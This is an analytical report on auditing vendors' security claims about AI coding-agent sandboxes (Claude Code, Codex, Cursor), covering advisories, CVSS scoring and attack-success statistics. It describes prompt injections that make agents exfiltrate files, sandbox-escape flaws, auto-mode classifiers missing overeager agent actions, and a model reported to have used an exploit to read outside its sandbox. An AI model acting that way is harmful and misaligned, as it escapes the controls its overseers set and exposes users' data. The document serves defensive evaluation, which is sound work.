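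Brevity only partly excuses an imprecise announcement. The code editor Zed announced that its agent panel's "terminal and fetch tools are now sandboxed by default", and in the next sentence listed the default rules, which forbid writing outside the project directories, writing to .git and making network requests. Zed also said it had not solved the problem of agents that cannot judge what a user would want. Anthropic could have made its sentence about directories more precise without lengthening it, by promising to stop Claude's shell commands from changing files outside specific directories.

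A better point in Anthropic's favour is that it published its own failures. In the May 2026 overview, Anthropic described three reported flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. It also described how Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, could send a user's files to an attacker through an address on the product's allowlist. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," it wrote. A company trying to hide the limits of its sandboxes would be unlikely to publish that. But Anthropic chose which cases to include, so readers can't tell from the overview how many failures there were.

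### How the documentation changed

In a note of 30 May 2026 recommending Anthropic's overview, the software developer Simon Willison complained that sandboxing products are "rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He had earlier argued on the forum Hacker News, as simonw, that if a sandbox requires expert knowledge of macOS, few people will use it, and those who do are liable to make mistakes.

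A Cursor user made a similar complaint in the forum thread *Deep dive on sandbox*, posted about a week after Auto-review arrived. The user found the feature either impractical or impossible to understand and asked for a technical training video of one to two hours. Cursor replied with a link to the documentation and a one-sentence summary of the sandbox: read-only access outside the workspace, restricted network access, and permission to write to a temporary folder. It added that "the devil is in the details". The summary is accurate but omits who may approve a command that leaves the sandbox.

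Anthropic's texts on the Claude Code sandbox became more exact over the year:

| Text | What the sandbox covers | Strongest general statement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, October 2025 | "Claude"; further down, the bash tool | "ensures that Claude can only access or modify specific directories" |
| Guide, November 2025 | The bash tool and programs it starts; no section on what is left out | "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure" |
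| Guide, May 2026 | The same, with a closing section that excludes file tools and computer use | "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure" |
| Guide, October 2026 | "shell commands only", in the opening paragraph | "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary" |

In May, Anthropic stated only at the end of the guide that the file tools were outside the sandbox. By October, it stated this at the beginning, which is the most useful change. Willison's complaint therefore fits Anthropic less well than it did in 2025. However, the warning about incomplete isolation is still near the end, and the guide is now so long that a reader can miss it.

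Users' questions sometimes lead vendors to improve their documentation. In the forum thread *Cursor 2.5*, about new network controls, Cursor replied to one user, "Great callout. That has been added to the docs." An auditor should record the date of each addition, since users who read the documentation earlier did not have it.

### Claims that grew in the retelling

Some exaggerations come from people writing about a product. The Japanese translation of the announcement credits Anthropic with saying that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts by 84%. A third-party English summary of Anthropic's post describes the reduction as occurring "while maintaining security posture". *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a post by the consultancy Develeap, goes further and reports that prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing "while actually increasing security".

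Anthropic claimed elsewhere in the announcement that its sandboxing features increase security. Develeap combined that claim with the figure, which makes it appear that one internal test measured both. The auditor should hold Anthropic responsible for the word "safely", which is vague enough to criticise on its own, and attribute to Develeap the suggestion that the test measured security.

Two days after the launch, *Anthropic's Claude Code is Transforming Secure Code Execution with Sandboxing* (Berkowitz, 2025) credited the new features with "maximizing protection against evolving threats". This was broader than Anthropic's own claims, which named particular dangers, such as stolen SSH keys and downloaded malware, and made no promise about new ones.

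InfoQ was more careful and attributed the claims to Anthropic with phrases such as "the company states". It still reported that "Claude" could access only specific directories, without mentioning that the sandbox covered only shell commands. The broad claim was Anthropic's own, and InfoQ quoted it correctly.

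## Restating a promise so that it can be tested

"Claude can only access or modify specific directories" looks like one promise, but no single test could settle it. A tester would first have to decide what "Claude" includes, whether the sandbox has to be on, and who is trying to get past it. Two fair testers could decide differently and reach opposite results. An auditor therefore rewrites each recorded promise as one or more narrower statements before looking for evidence, using a form like this:

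> In [product and version], with [settings], [component] cannot [action] [object], even if [threat].

For Claude Code, the restated promise might read: "In version 2.1.285 on a Mac, with the sandbox on and no other settings changed, a shell command that Claude runs cannot create a file in the user's home folder, even if a hidden instruction tells Claude to try." If the project is in its own folder and a new file appears in the home folder, the statement is false.

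Most of these parts come from the claim record, but the threat often doesn't, because vendors seldom specify one for a particular promise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection has taken it over, or it has a goal of its own. The reason shouldn't matter for a limit that the operating system enforces. A program written to attack the sandbox itself is a different threat, and the restated promise has to make clear whether it covers that threat.

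The restated promise must not be stronger than the original. If the original never mentioned kernels, an auditor who adds "even if the program exploits a flaw in the kernel" is testing their own claim. It is better to test the weaker promise and record the stronger one as an open question.

### Six statements from one sentence

The table compares the sentence from Anthropic's announcement with the October 2026 guide, so the results apply only to the recent version of the product. Each row assumes that the sandbox is on and its other settings are unchanged.

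| Narrower statement | What the guide provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sandboxed command cannot change files outside the working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user added | The same rule, with an exception for some git projects | Supported |
| A sandboxed command cannot read files outside specific folders | Commands can read nearly the whole computer unless the user turns on a read block | Limited |
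| Claude's own file tools cannot read or change files outside specific folders | Permission rules decide, and the sandbox does not apply | Limited |
| Local MCP servers and command hooks cannot do so either | They run with the user's full access | Contradicted |
| A command that fails in the sandbox cannot run again outside it | The permission mode and other settings decide | Limited |
| The limit on writing withstands a program built to attack the sandbox or the kernel | A general warning that isolation is incomplete | Left open |

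Because of the git exception, a tester could easily mistake a permitted file change for a sandbox escape. Git lets a developer keep a second working copy of a project, called a linked worktree, which shares its history with the main copy. When Claude works in a linked worktree, the sandbox also lets commands write to the main copy's .git folder so that git can record changes, although the hooks and configuration there stay protected.

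Anthropic might defend the word "access" by pointing out that the sandbox denies access to some directories, but "only specific directories" suggests a short list of permitted ones.

In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses every retry outside the sandbox, so the statement about retries is true. In auto mode, the statement is only as reliable as the classifier's judgment.

Adding the six results into a score would be a mistake, because developers worry about different risks. As long as a command stays in the sandbox, the announcement's promise holds for a developer who mainly fears that the command will delete files elsewhere on the disk, but not for one who fears that it will read their SSH keys.

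### Who can check a statement

Anyone with the product can check some of a vendor's security claims. Anthropic's guide includes a few harmless commands for checking that the sandbox works, one of which tries to create an empty file in the home folder. The tester has to ask Claude to run them, because commands the tester types directly usually run outside the sandbox. The tester also has to decline if Claude offers to retry a command outside the sandbox. A tester who misses either point may report that the sandbox failed when the command actually ran outside it.

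OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a Codex command that runs any program the user picks under the sandbox, without involving the model. On a Mac, it can also log what the sandbox blocked. This makes a test easy to repeat exactly, but it tests only the sandbox and can't show that Codex puts every command the model runs into it. Anthropic's check goes through the agent, so it covers that step too, but it depends on the model to run the line as asked.

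Codex and Anthropic's sandbox runtime both have published code, which helps answer questions that a few trials can't, such as whether a list of protected paths has gaps.

Other statements can be tested only by a customer with logs. Codex can export a record of each session, although this is off by default. The record includes the sandbox and approval settings at the start, each approval or refusal, whether a person or a configured rule made that decision, and a snippet of each tool's output. A company could use these records to check across thousands of sessions whether Codex requested approval before using the network. Codex writes the records itself, so any action it failed to log would be missing from them, and the company's own firewall logs would be better evidence.

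Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic reports that security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. Cowork at first ran entirely in a virtual machine, and the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

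Often only the vendor can test a promise about a hosted system. OpenAI promises that Codex cloud's containers prevent access to the user's own computer and to "unrelated data". It also says that secrets have been removed by the time the agent phase starts, which a customer can test by looking for one of their own secrets during that phase. But the customer can't see how well the container separates their data from other customers' data, and trying to reach that data would be an attack. For this, an auditor has to rely on what the vendor discloses or on an outside assessor given access by the vendor.

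Some statements are too vague to check. OpenAI opens the same page by writing that Codex "helps protect your code and data and reduces the risk of misuse". A single blocked command would make "helps protect" true, and OpenAI doesn't say what the reduced risk is being compared with. Words like "secure" and "enterprise-grade" are also hard to test, because a vendor can answer any reported flaw by saying that the word never covered it. The auditor should mark such wording as untestable and move on. Little is lost by doing so with OpenAI's opening, because precise statements about the network and the workspace follow almost immediately.

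### One exception and many clean reports

A claim containing "cannot" covers every command and every file of the kind it describes, so one exception refutes it. However, someone else must be able to reproduce the exception in the stated version with the stated settings. Otherwise, the cause may be a forgotten rule that excluded the command from the sandbox, or a sandbox that never started.

No number of clean tests can prove that a sandbox is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the general point that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. A clean record is still some evidence of security if capable people have looked hard for flaws and would have published what they found, but it is almost no evidence if nobody has looked.

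Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a sandbox gap that had gone unnoticed. An outside partner testing the model caught it reading information outside the sandbox the partner had set up, then investigated and found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Until then, the lack of a report about Fable 5 had suggested that the sandbox was secure.

A refutation applies only to the statement it refutes. It doesn't show how often the failure happens or whether other versions have it. After the vendor fixes the flaw, the statement about the new version starts with no known exceptions, but that doesn't prove it true.

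The wording of a promise can also determine whether an incident counts as an exception to it. In the Claude Cowork case, files left through an address on the product's allowlist. That is consistent with the promise "Commands can connect only to permitted addresses," but it would break the promise "A hijacked agent cannot send the user's files to an attacker." Anthropic's remark that the sandbox "worked perfectly" is fair about connections, but it would not answer a customer who had relied on the promise about files.

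Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, also concludes that observation can't refute a claim that some measure is *necessary* for security, because the counterexample would have to be a system known to be secure without it. Anthropic makes such a claim when it says a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. The claim is probably right, but the auditor should test the mechanism behind it by checking whether a command with unrestricted network access and a readable key can send the key out.

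### Boundaries and rates

The six-row table contains only claims about boundaries, meaning what a component can or cannot do. A single failure is weak evidence against a claim about a rate, meaning how often something happens. If a vendor reports that attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, a researcher's demonstration of one successful attack is consistent with that rate.

Anthropic's May 2026 overview includes results from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. The overview also reports that auto mode's classifier caught roughly 83% of overeager actions before they took effect. Anthropic fairly cites these figures as a reason not to rely on the model alone. It also gives critics more data than its rivals do. When VentureBeat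 compared vendors' safety documents in mid-2026, it found that OpenAI published a single score for prompt injection and Google published none.

When a promise gives a rate rather than a boundary, the auditor also has to state how many cases there were, who chose them, what counted as a success and how many attempts the attacker had.

The number of attempts can change how secure a system appears. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999^100). The reported 5–6% is lower, but the difference could be due to rounding, since 0.055% also rounds to 0.1%. The gap is much larger for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported success rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100 in a Gray Swan benchmark, where independent attempts would have given over 99%. This is probably because some test cases are easy to break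 and others are very hard, so further attempts at the hard ones add little.

The result also depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. In one coding test in the September system card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, but at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. Both figures accurately describe the same test, so a vendor could quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

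Benchmarks also go out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the one behind the 0.1% and 5–6% figures because its models scored so well that the benchmark was no longer useful for distinguishing them. On its replacement, Fable 5.1 also scored 0.1% for one attempt, and 1.0% within 15. These figures can't be combined with the older ones to show a trend.

### How much a small test can show

In Anthropic's internal exercise with the emailed prompt, data left in 24 of 25 runs, or 96%. With so few runs, the true rate is uncertain, and the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 99%. If the true rate were 80%, 24 or more successes in 25 runs would occur only about 3% of the time. The uncertainty makes little practical difference here, since a prompt that works even 80% of the time is bad enough.

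Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the prompt with file and network limits in place, so its conclusion that only those limits would have held is a strong inference from how such limits work.

It is easy to read too much into a test with no failures. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of 100 independent trials all succeeding would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a rate just under 3% is still compatible with a perfect score at the 95% confidence level. In general, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect score is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

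The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate, which is a very good result but doesn't show that the problem is solved. A later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs had no successes in 720 attempts, made up of ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. Attempts at the same scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once gives a bound of about 4%, compared with 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

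The 83% figure for auto mode rests on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The Wilson interval runs from roughly 70% to 91%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are not among them. Other tests of the same feature gave quite different results:

| Test of auto mode's classifier | Missed |
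|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic staff sessions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |

The figure from 1,000 cases is the most precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but those cases were artificial, and Anthropic itself warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately vague requests. The classifier also changed between some of these tests, but the choice of cases probably explains much of the spread in miss rates.

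This is also why none of the intervals applies to a real attacker. They account for chance in which cases were sampled, and they hold only if future cases come from the same source. An attacker doesn't pick cases at random. Someone who can practise in private will discard 99 prompts that fail and keep sending the one that works until it stops working. The 24 of 25 result came from one such prompt, chosen by a researcher who wanted it to succeed, so the result doesn't contradict the 0.1% benchmark figure.

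Gray Swan later built a stronger version of the automated attacker and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, up from 2.68% for the earlier version. With Anthropic's additional injection detectors on, it succeeded in 18.21%, up from 0.39%. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it attacked, while real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection with every attempt. So the 91% rate doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed either. But the scenarios and the model were the same in both runs, so an auditor's record of "2.68%" would not account for the thirtyfold increase unless it named the attacker.

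## Gathering and weighing independent reports

Once an auditor has restated a promise narrowly enough to test, they check whether anyone has seen it fail. They usually start with the vendor's security advisories, which for many coding agents are on GitHub. Next they consult the CVE catalogue and then the researcher credited in the advisory. Finally, they search conference archives and the trade press, which sometimes cover flaws that never got an advisory.

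For basic facts such as affected versions, the sources deserve trust in roughly this order:

| Source | What it can establish | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor advisory | That the flaw existed, and which versions had it | The vendor, if the description is narrow |
| CVE or OSV entry | An identifier and a version range that anyone can look up | Often the vendor, whose wording the entry repeats |
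| Researcher's own account | What the researcher tested, how far the failure went, what the vendor replied | The researcher, through reputation and bounties, and often an employer with something to sell |
| Conference talk | That similar flaws occur in many products | The same people, who also need a striking title |
| Trade press | That a report exists, and sometimes a vendor's answer to it | The outlet, through readers and advertising |

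A vendor's advisory ranks first among reports of a flaw because the vendor is admitting the flaw exists. Anthropic, for example, has no reason to invent a flaw in Claude Code. It has less reason to be forthcoming about how far an attacker could have got or how long the fix took, and the researcher's account is usually fuller on those points.

### Entries that repeat one another

An entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may only repeat the vendor's advisory, so it is not necessarily independent confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* covers a flaw that let Claude Code write files outside the workspace. GitHub supplied the score and classification, NVD added no score, and the only reference links to Anthropic's advisory. NIST, which runs the database, warns that it does not necessarily "concur with the facts presented" on the sites it links to. OSV, a database of flaws in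 open-source packages, is useful for checking exact package versions, but it also takes much of its content from GitHub's advisories. The same flaw may therefore appear in the advisory, NVD and OSV but have only one source.

Some entries contain a second opinion. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), on an earlier Cursor flaw, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no known exploitation and a "total" technical impact. CISA assessed the flaw 27 minutes after the entry appeared, so it almost certainly relied on the description and did not test the product.

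Trade press is mainly useful for finding the original research. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, names the company behind the research, Novee, and the conference where it presented. The site also discloses that it may earn money when readers click on partners' links. Journalists can sometimes get an answer where researchers can't. For example, Cursor gave its first detailed public response to one disputed report only after media enquiries.

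Summaries need checking against the work they summarise. While compiling a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi found a search summary with a breakdown attributed to the study of 290 file-misuse reports, but the figures added up to only 204. The study's abstract had no such breakdown, so Rashidi left it out. That was cautious, though the breakdown could still appear elsewhere in the paper.

### Confirming a report

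A report is easier to rely on if it names the affected version, if the vendor has acknowledged the finding, if a fix exists, or if someone else has reproduced the finding. Few reports meet all four conditions. The version matters most for an audit because without it nobody can tell which of the vendor's claims applied. A report that names the version and meets any one of the other conditions is usually solid enough to compare with a claim record.

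CVE-2026-39861 passes easily. It affected versions of Claude Code before 2.1.64, that version fixed it, and Anthropic published the advisory.

The disputed Cursor report is harder to weigh. In December 2025, Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, told Cursor that opening a malicious project on Windows could run code without the user's consent. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026), the report was ruled out of scope, but HackerOne, which runs Cursor's bug bounty programme, then reproduced the flaw in January. Mindgard retested it in version 3.2.16 on 30 April, and there was still no fix or advisory when it published its account on 14 July. A named version and a second reproduction are enough to accept that the behaviour existed, even without a fix.

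Mindgard puts the number of Cursor releases during the wait at more than 70 in one passage of its account and at least 197 in another. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of release, but an auditor should check Cursor's changelog before quoting either.

Entrants in a public contest can also reproduce a flaw. Rashidi describes a category for coding agents at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe or permission-free mode, which makes the results easier to compare with vendors' promises about normal use. One entrant won $40,000 for a flaw in Codex, and two separate entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about. These duplicates are good evidence that the flaws are real, but each flaw should count only once.

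### Who gains from a report

Many of the people who look for flaws in agents work for companies that sell agent security. Mindgard, which sells specialised AI security testing, argues in its post about Cursor that the need for such testing is growing. A reproduced flaw is real whatever the researcher's motive, but a commercial motive is a reason to be wary of words like "critical", claims about a whole industry, and any recommended remedy that is the researcher's own product.

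Vendors have an incentive to play down reported flaws. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) summarises Cursor's reply that the report fell outside both its bounty programme and its definition of a security issue. Cursor reasoned that customers share responsibility for security and must judge the repositories they open. Mindgard answers that a developer can't make that judgment if opening a folder to inspect it already runs code. Mindgard's argument is stronger, since people often open a project to decide whether to trust it. Cursor conceded that it should have told Mindgard of its decision directly.

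Vendors may also classify the same behaviour differently. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes agents that ask once whether to trust a project and don't ask again when its configuration changes. Mindgard considers this the same pattern that Cursor treated as a vulnerability in 2025, with a CVE and a fix 13 days after disclosure. When Mindgard reported the behaviour to three other vendors in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational and Google called the behaviour intended.

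OpenAI objected that prompting users again after every change would tire them, a reasonable worry because people quickly stop reading prompts. Mindgard replied that these configuration files rarely change, so most users would see very few extra prompts. Whichever side is right, a tally of CVEs would count this pattern against Cursor, which fixed it, but not against the three vendors that did not.

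### One flaw, several scores

The security company Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) lists the flaw at 7.7 ("high") on CVSS version 4.0 and at 10.0 ("critical"), the maximum, on version 3.1. Wiz labels the page as AI-generated, so an auditor should use it to find the scores and then check them elsewhere.

The CVSS formula combines a short list of inputs, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to take part. Version 3.1 gives 10.0 only if the scorer enters that no user takes part and that the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. GitHub's inputs for version 4.0 differ on both, recording some passive involvement by the user and no harm to other systems. The scores therefore differ partly because the formula changed and partly because someone judged the same flaw differently. How far the harm spreads is hard to judge for any sandbox escape, because the answer depends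 on whether the scorer treats the host as a separate system.

Wiz also gives the flaw an EPSS score of about 0.17%, which is a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days. The other two numbers don't measure how likely an attack is.

Scores for the same flaw can differ even when they use the same version of CVSS. For CVE-2026-26268, a flaw in how Cursor protected git's settings, Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) gives 8.0 and PT Security's *PT-2026-8013* (2026) gives 9.9, both on version 3.1. The only inputs that differ are attack complexity and required privileges, which Tenable rates as high and PT Security rates as low. Lowering only the complexity rating would raise Tenable's score to 9.1, and lowering only the privileges rating would raise it to 8.5.

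Prompt injection makes both complexity and privileges hard to rate. An injected instruction doesn't always work, which is a reason to rate complexity high. The attacker may have no account on the developer's machine, but the agent that follows the instruction has all the developer's rights. GitHub entered "none" for privileges when it rated the Claude Code flaw, which also starts with prompt injection. Across these two broadly similar attacks, the entries for privileges were "none", "low" and "high".

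Tenable also lists a score of 6.8, or "medium", for the Cursor flaw under the older CVSS version 2. The same flaw has therefore been rated medium, high and critical. The claim record should include the inputs to the score as well as the scorer and CVSS version, so that a reader who disagrees with an input can recalculate.

### Eighty-one reports and seventeen CVEs

The largest single count comes from Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026. The speakers, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, list their reports to vendors in three summary tables, with the number of CVEs beside each product. Added up by product, the tables give these totals:

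| Product | Command rules | File access | Sandbox escapes | All reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Sixteen others | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Total | 26 | 42 | 13 | 81 | 17 |

If each CVE covers one report, 21% of the reports received a CVE. The speakers give totals of 43 reports about file access and, on a closing slide, 18 CVEs, but the rows add up to 42 and 17. The share is about a fifth with either set of totals.

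Ten of the 17 CVEs were only reserved at the time, meaning that they had identifiers but no published details. A reader searching the public catalogue would have found at most seven, or 9% of the reports. Sandbox escapes had the lowest proportion of CVEs, with one for 13 reports.

That one was for Claude Code and may well be CVE-2026-39861. Wiz credits that flaw to "philts", which looks like it's short for Philip Tsukerman. If so, the talk and the advisory describe the same discovery and aren't independent evidence.

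A report without a CVE isn't necessarily weak. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe many further fixes and acknowledgements, and they found that most large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign identifiers. They also note that some vendors don't consider these results severe. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor paid them about $50,000 in bounties, or roughly $1,000 for each of the 48 reports on those companies' products. Companies rarely pay for reports they consider worthless, but the average doesn't show which reports they paid for.

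The reported number of vulnerabilities also changed over time. The abstract in Thinkst's *Bad Vibes* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security talks, gives more than 70, while the closing slide gives "81+", the total when the speakers stopped counting.

### Tracing the count of 37

Writers on agent security often repeat that Mindgard found 37 flaws in more than 15 AI coding tools. The figure comes from a talk by Piotr Ryciak, who tests AI systems for Mindgard, at the [un]prompted conference in March 2026. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026), the company's page about the talk, names several of the products and describes both patched and unpatched issues, but it doesn't give the number 37. It links to the slides and demonstration videos, where readers can check the count.

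The figure of 37 vulnerabilities appears in secondary accounts that differ slightly on what it covers. Conference Intel's *Best Talks at [un]prompted 2026* reports them across more than 15 *vendors*. Enyioha, in *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, writes of more than 15 *tools* in one place and of vendors in another. The difference matters because one vendor can make several tools, as Google does. Enyioha also discloses a tie to OpenCode, one of the affected products, and argues that the whole industry shares the problem. That is a fair reading of the evidence, though it also suits the maker of an affected tool. An auditor can safely write that Ryciak's talk reportedly covered 37 flaws, but would need the list of flaws to use that number to compare products.

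*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) describes more than two dozen flaws that researchers documented during August 2025. A separate six-month investigation, IDEsaster, found more than thirty. OODA Loop's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an ‘IDEsaster’* reports at least 24 CVEs for them, a far higher share than for Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's findings. Adding these totals together could count some flaws twice, because the projects examined many of the same products.

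Counts of vulnerabilities in AI-written code are easy to mistake for counts of sandbox vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Georgia Tech researchers traced at least 35 new CVEs in March 2026 to code written by AI. Those flaws are in software that agents produced, so they are not evidence about the agents' own sandboxes.

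### Why the counts don't rank products

In the Black Hat figures, Codex looks flawless and Claude Code looks poor if you count only CVEs, but their report counts are much closer, at 10 for Codex and 14 for Claude Code. Even the report counts are weak evidence for comparing the two, because the speakers don't give the time they spent on each product, and researchers tend to find more problems in a tool they study for longer.

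Researchers spend more time on popular tools. Finding a flaw in a widely used product brings them more attention and often a larger bounty, and a contest that offers prizes for three named agents draws people to those three.

Published source code makes a product easier to examine, but Cursor's 13 reports show that closed code is no great obstacle to determined people. Publishing the code probably makes the most difference for products that few people have studied.

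Vendors' habits also affect the record. Wiz lists five CVEs for Claude Code published between April and June 2026. Claude Code may have had more flaws than its rivals in those months, or Anthropic may have been readier to publish them, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Cline, Crush, Kilo Code, OpenCode and Roo Code, all smaller tools with published code, account for eight reports in the Black Hat tables and seven of the reserved CVEs. The code for Codex and Gemini CLI is also public, yet they had 16 reports and no CVEs. Published code alone therefore can't explain which reports get CVEs, and the vendor's policy probably matters more.

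A product with many advisories may be safer than its rivals if they fix flaws silently or not at all. An auditor can still use the individual reports behind the count by comparing each one with the vendor claim it contradicts.

### Measuring the engines directly

Andronchik and Lokhmakov avoided some of these problems in their comparison of five sandbox products by running the same checks on each one. They also reviewed past CVEs, the speed of fixes and the use of fuzzing, and they declined to merge the results into one ranking.

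Their most useful finding for an audit is that sandbox products can be slow to adopt fixes to the engine they contain, which somebody else usually develops. When researchers and developers coordinated the disclosure of a flaw, the engine's fix was typically available the day the flaw became public. The products then took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer engine versions.

| Product | Type | Kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Engine version in the default set-up |
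|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted; not visible in the hosted service |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | Last changed in February 2025 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | 2 | Always current, since the product is the engine |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | Current |

The leaks expose details such as the host's processor model or disk serial numbers. These help an attacker recognise a machine but do not let the attacker escape the sandbox.

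Arrakis had the best CVE history of the four products whose engines had any record. But it also let sandboxed programs reach the most kernel features, and it was still installing an engine version more than fifteen months old. A clean history for an engine does not guarantee that a product built on it is up to date. When an advisory names a patched engine version, the auditor still has to check whether the product has adopted it.

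The installation method can also affect which fixes a sandbox includes. Daytona's standard set-up includes the recent fixes to its container engine, runc. Someone who instead installs runc from Ubuntu's archive misses three fixes from November 2025, which Ubuntu considered too intrusive to adapt for its version.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied only the case where an operator runs untrusted code on their own server. They left out attacks between customers who share a cloud service, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and attempts to exploit unpublished flaws. They used one Linux machine with default settings, so a different configuration could change several results.

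None of the five products is a coding agent, and the study doesn't cover Seatbelt or bubblewrap, which most of the local agents in this audit rely on. The study is more relevant to Anthropic's use of gVisor for claude.ai, though Anthropic's configuration may differ from the one on the test server.

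## Checking promises about where an agent can write

The vendors of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code promise that a sandboxed command can change files only in the workspace and a few other named places. This promise is specific enough that one reproducible report can refute it. Between September 2025 and June 2026, public advisories described five flaws that let an agent change files outside those places, all of which the vendors have fixed.

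The promise holds only if the vendor's code decides which folder is the workspace and passes that decision to the operating system, which then blocks sandboxed commands from writing elsewhere. Some parts of these products, such as Claude Code's file-editing tool, run outside the sandbox, so the vendor's code has to check their paths itself. A file outside the workspace can therefore change even when Seatbelt, Landlock or bubblewrap enforces its policy perfectly.

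### Codex: a boundary the model could move

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), dated 15 September, described the default sandbox for local use as designed to "Restrict file edits to the current workspace" and disable network access. It listed Seatbelt as the mechanism on Macs and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. OpenAI's announcement from the same day, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), described an "auto" mode that gave Codex full access to the workspace but required approval outside it.

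The advisory for CVE-2025-59532 came four days later, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), which credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw. Codex could treat a folder the model chose as the writable one, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and 0.39.0 as fixed. Users of the editor extension needed version 0.4.12. OpenAI probably made its September promise while affected versions were still current.

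Every command starts in a folder, called its working directory, and a model often has a good reason to choose a particular one. In the invoice example, it might run the tests from a subfolder. But if the date code came from a second project elsewhere on the disk and the model ran a command there, an affected version of Codex could let the command change that project, even though the developer had opened only the first.

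The advisory describes no particular attack. GitHub scored the flaw's severity on the assumption that an attacker has some basic access and a user is passively involved, but a model that picked the wrong folder by mistake could have caused the same failure. This matters for the audit because OpenAI had said the limit protected against "unintended consequences" as well as attacks.

OpenAI said the flaw did not affect the network block. A command that wrote to the wrong folder still couldn't send data out itself, but a program with network access might later run a file the command had left there.

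The advisory is also more exact than the documentation about what the boundary is. In its June 2026 guide, OpenAI wrote that the workspace includes "the current directory and temporary directories like /tmp". It didn't specify whether "current" means the folder where the user started Codex or the one where a command runs, and the flaw was a confusion of exactly those two. (Users can at least list the workspace folders with a status command.) According to the advisory, fixed versions base the boundary on where the user started the session. A restated promise should include that:

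> In Codex 0.39.0, with default settings and no user approval, a command that Codex runs cannot change files outside the temporary folders and the folder where the user started the session, even if the model sets a different folder for the command to run in.

### Cursor: the same mistake and a failed check

Cursor's promise was blunter. In its version 2.0 announcement, Cursor wrote that sandboxed commands could write to the open workspace and /tmp but could not write "files or directories anywhere else". According to the changelog for that version, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the sandbox was now on by default on Macs, after a beta in version 1.7.

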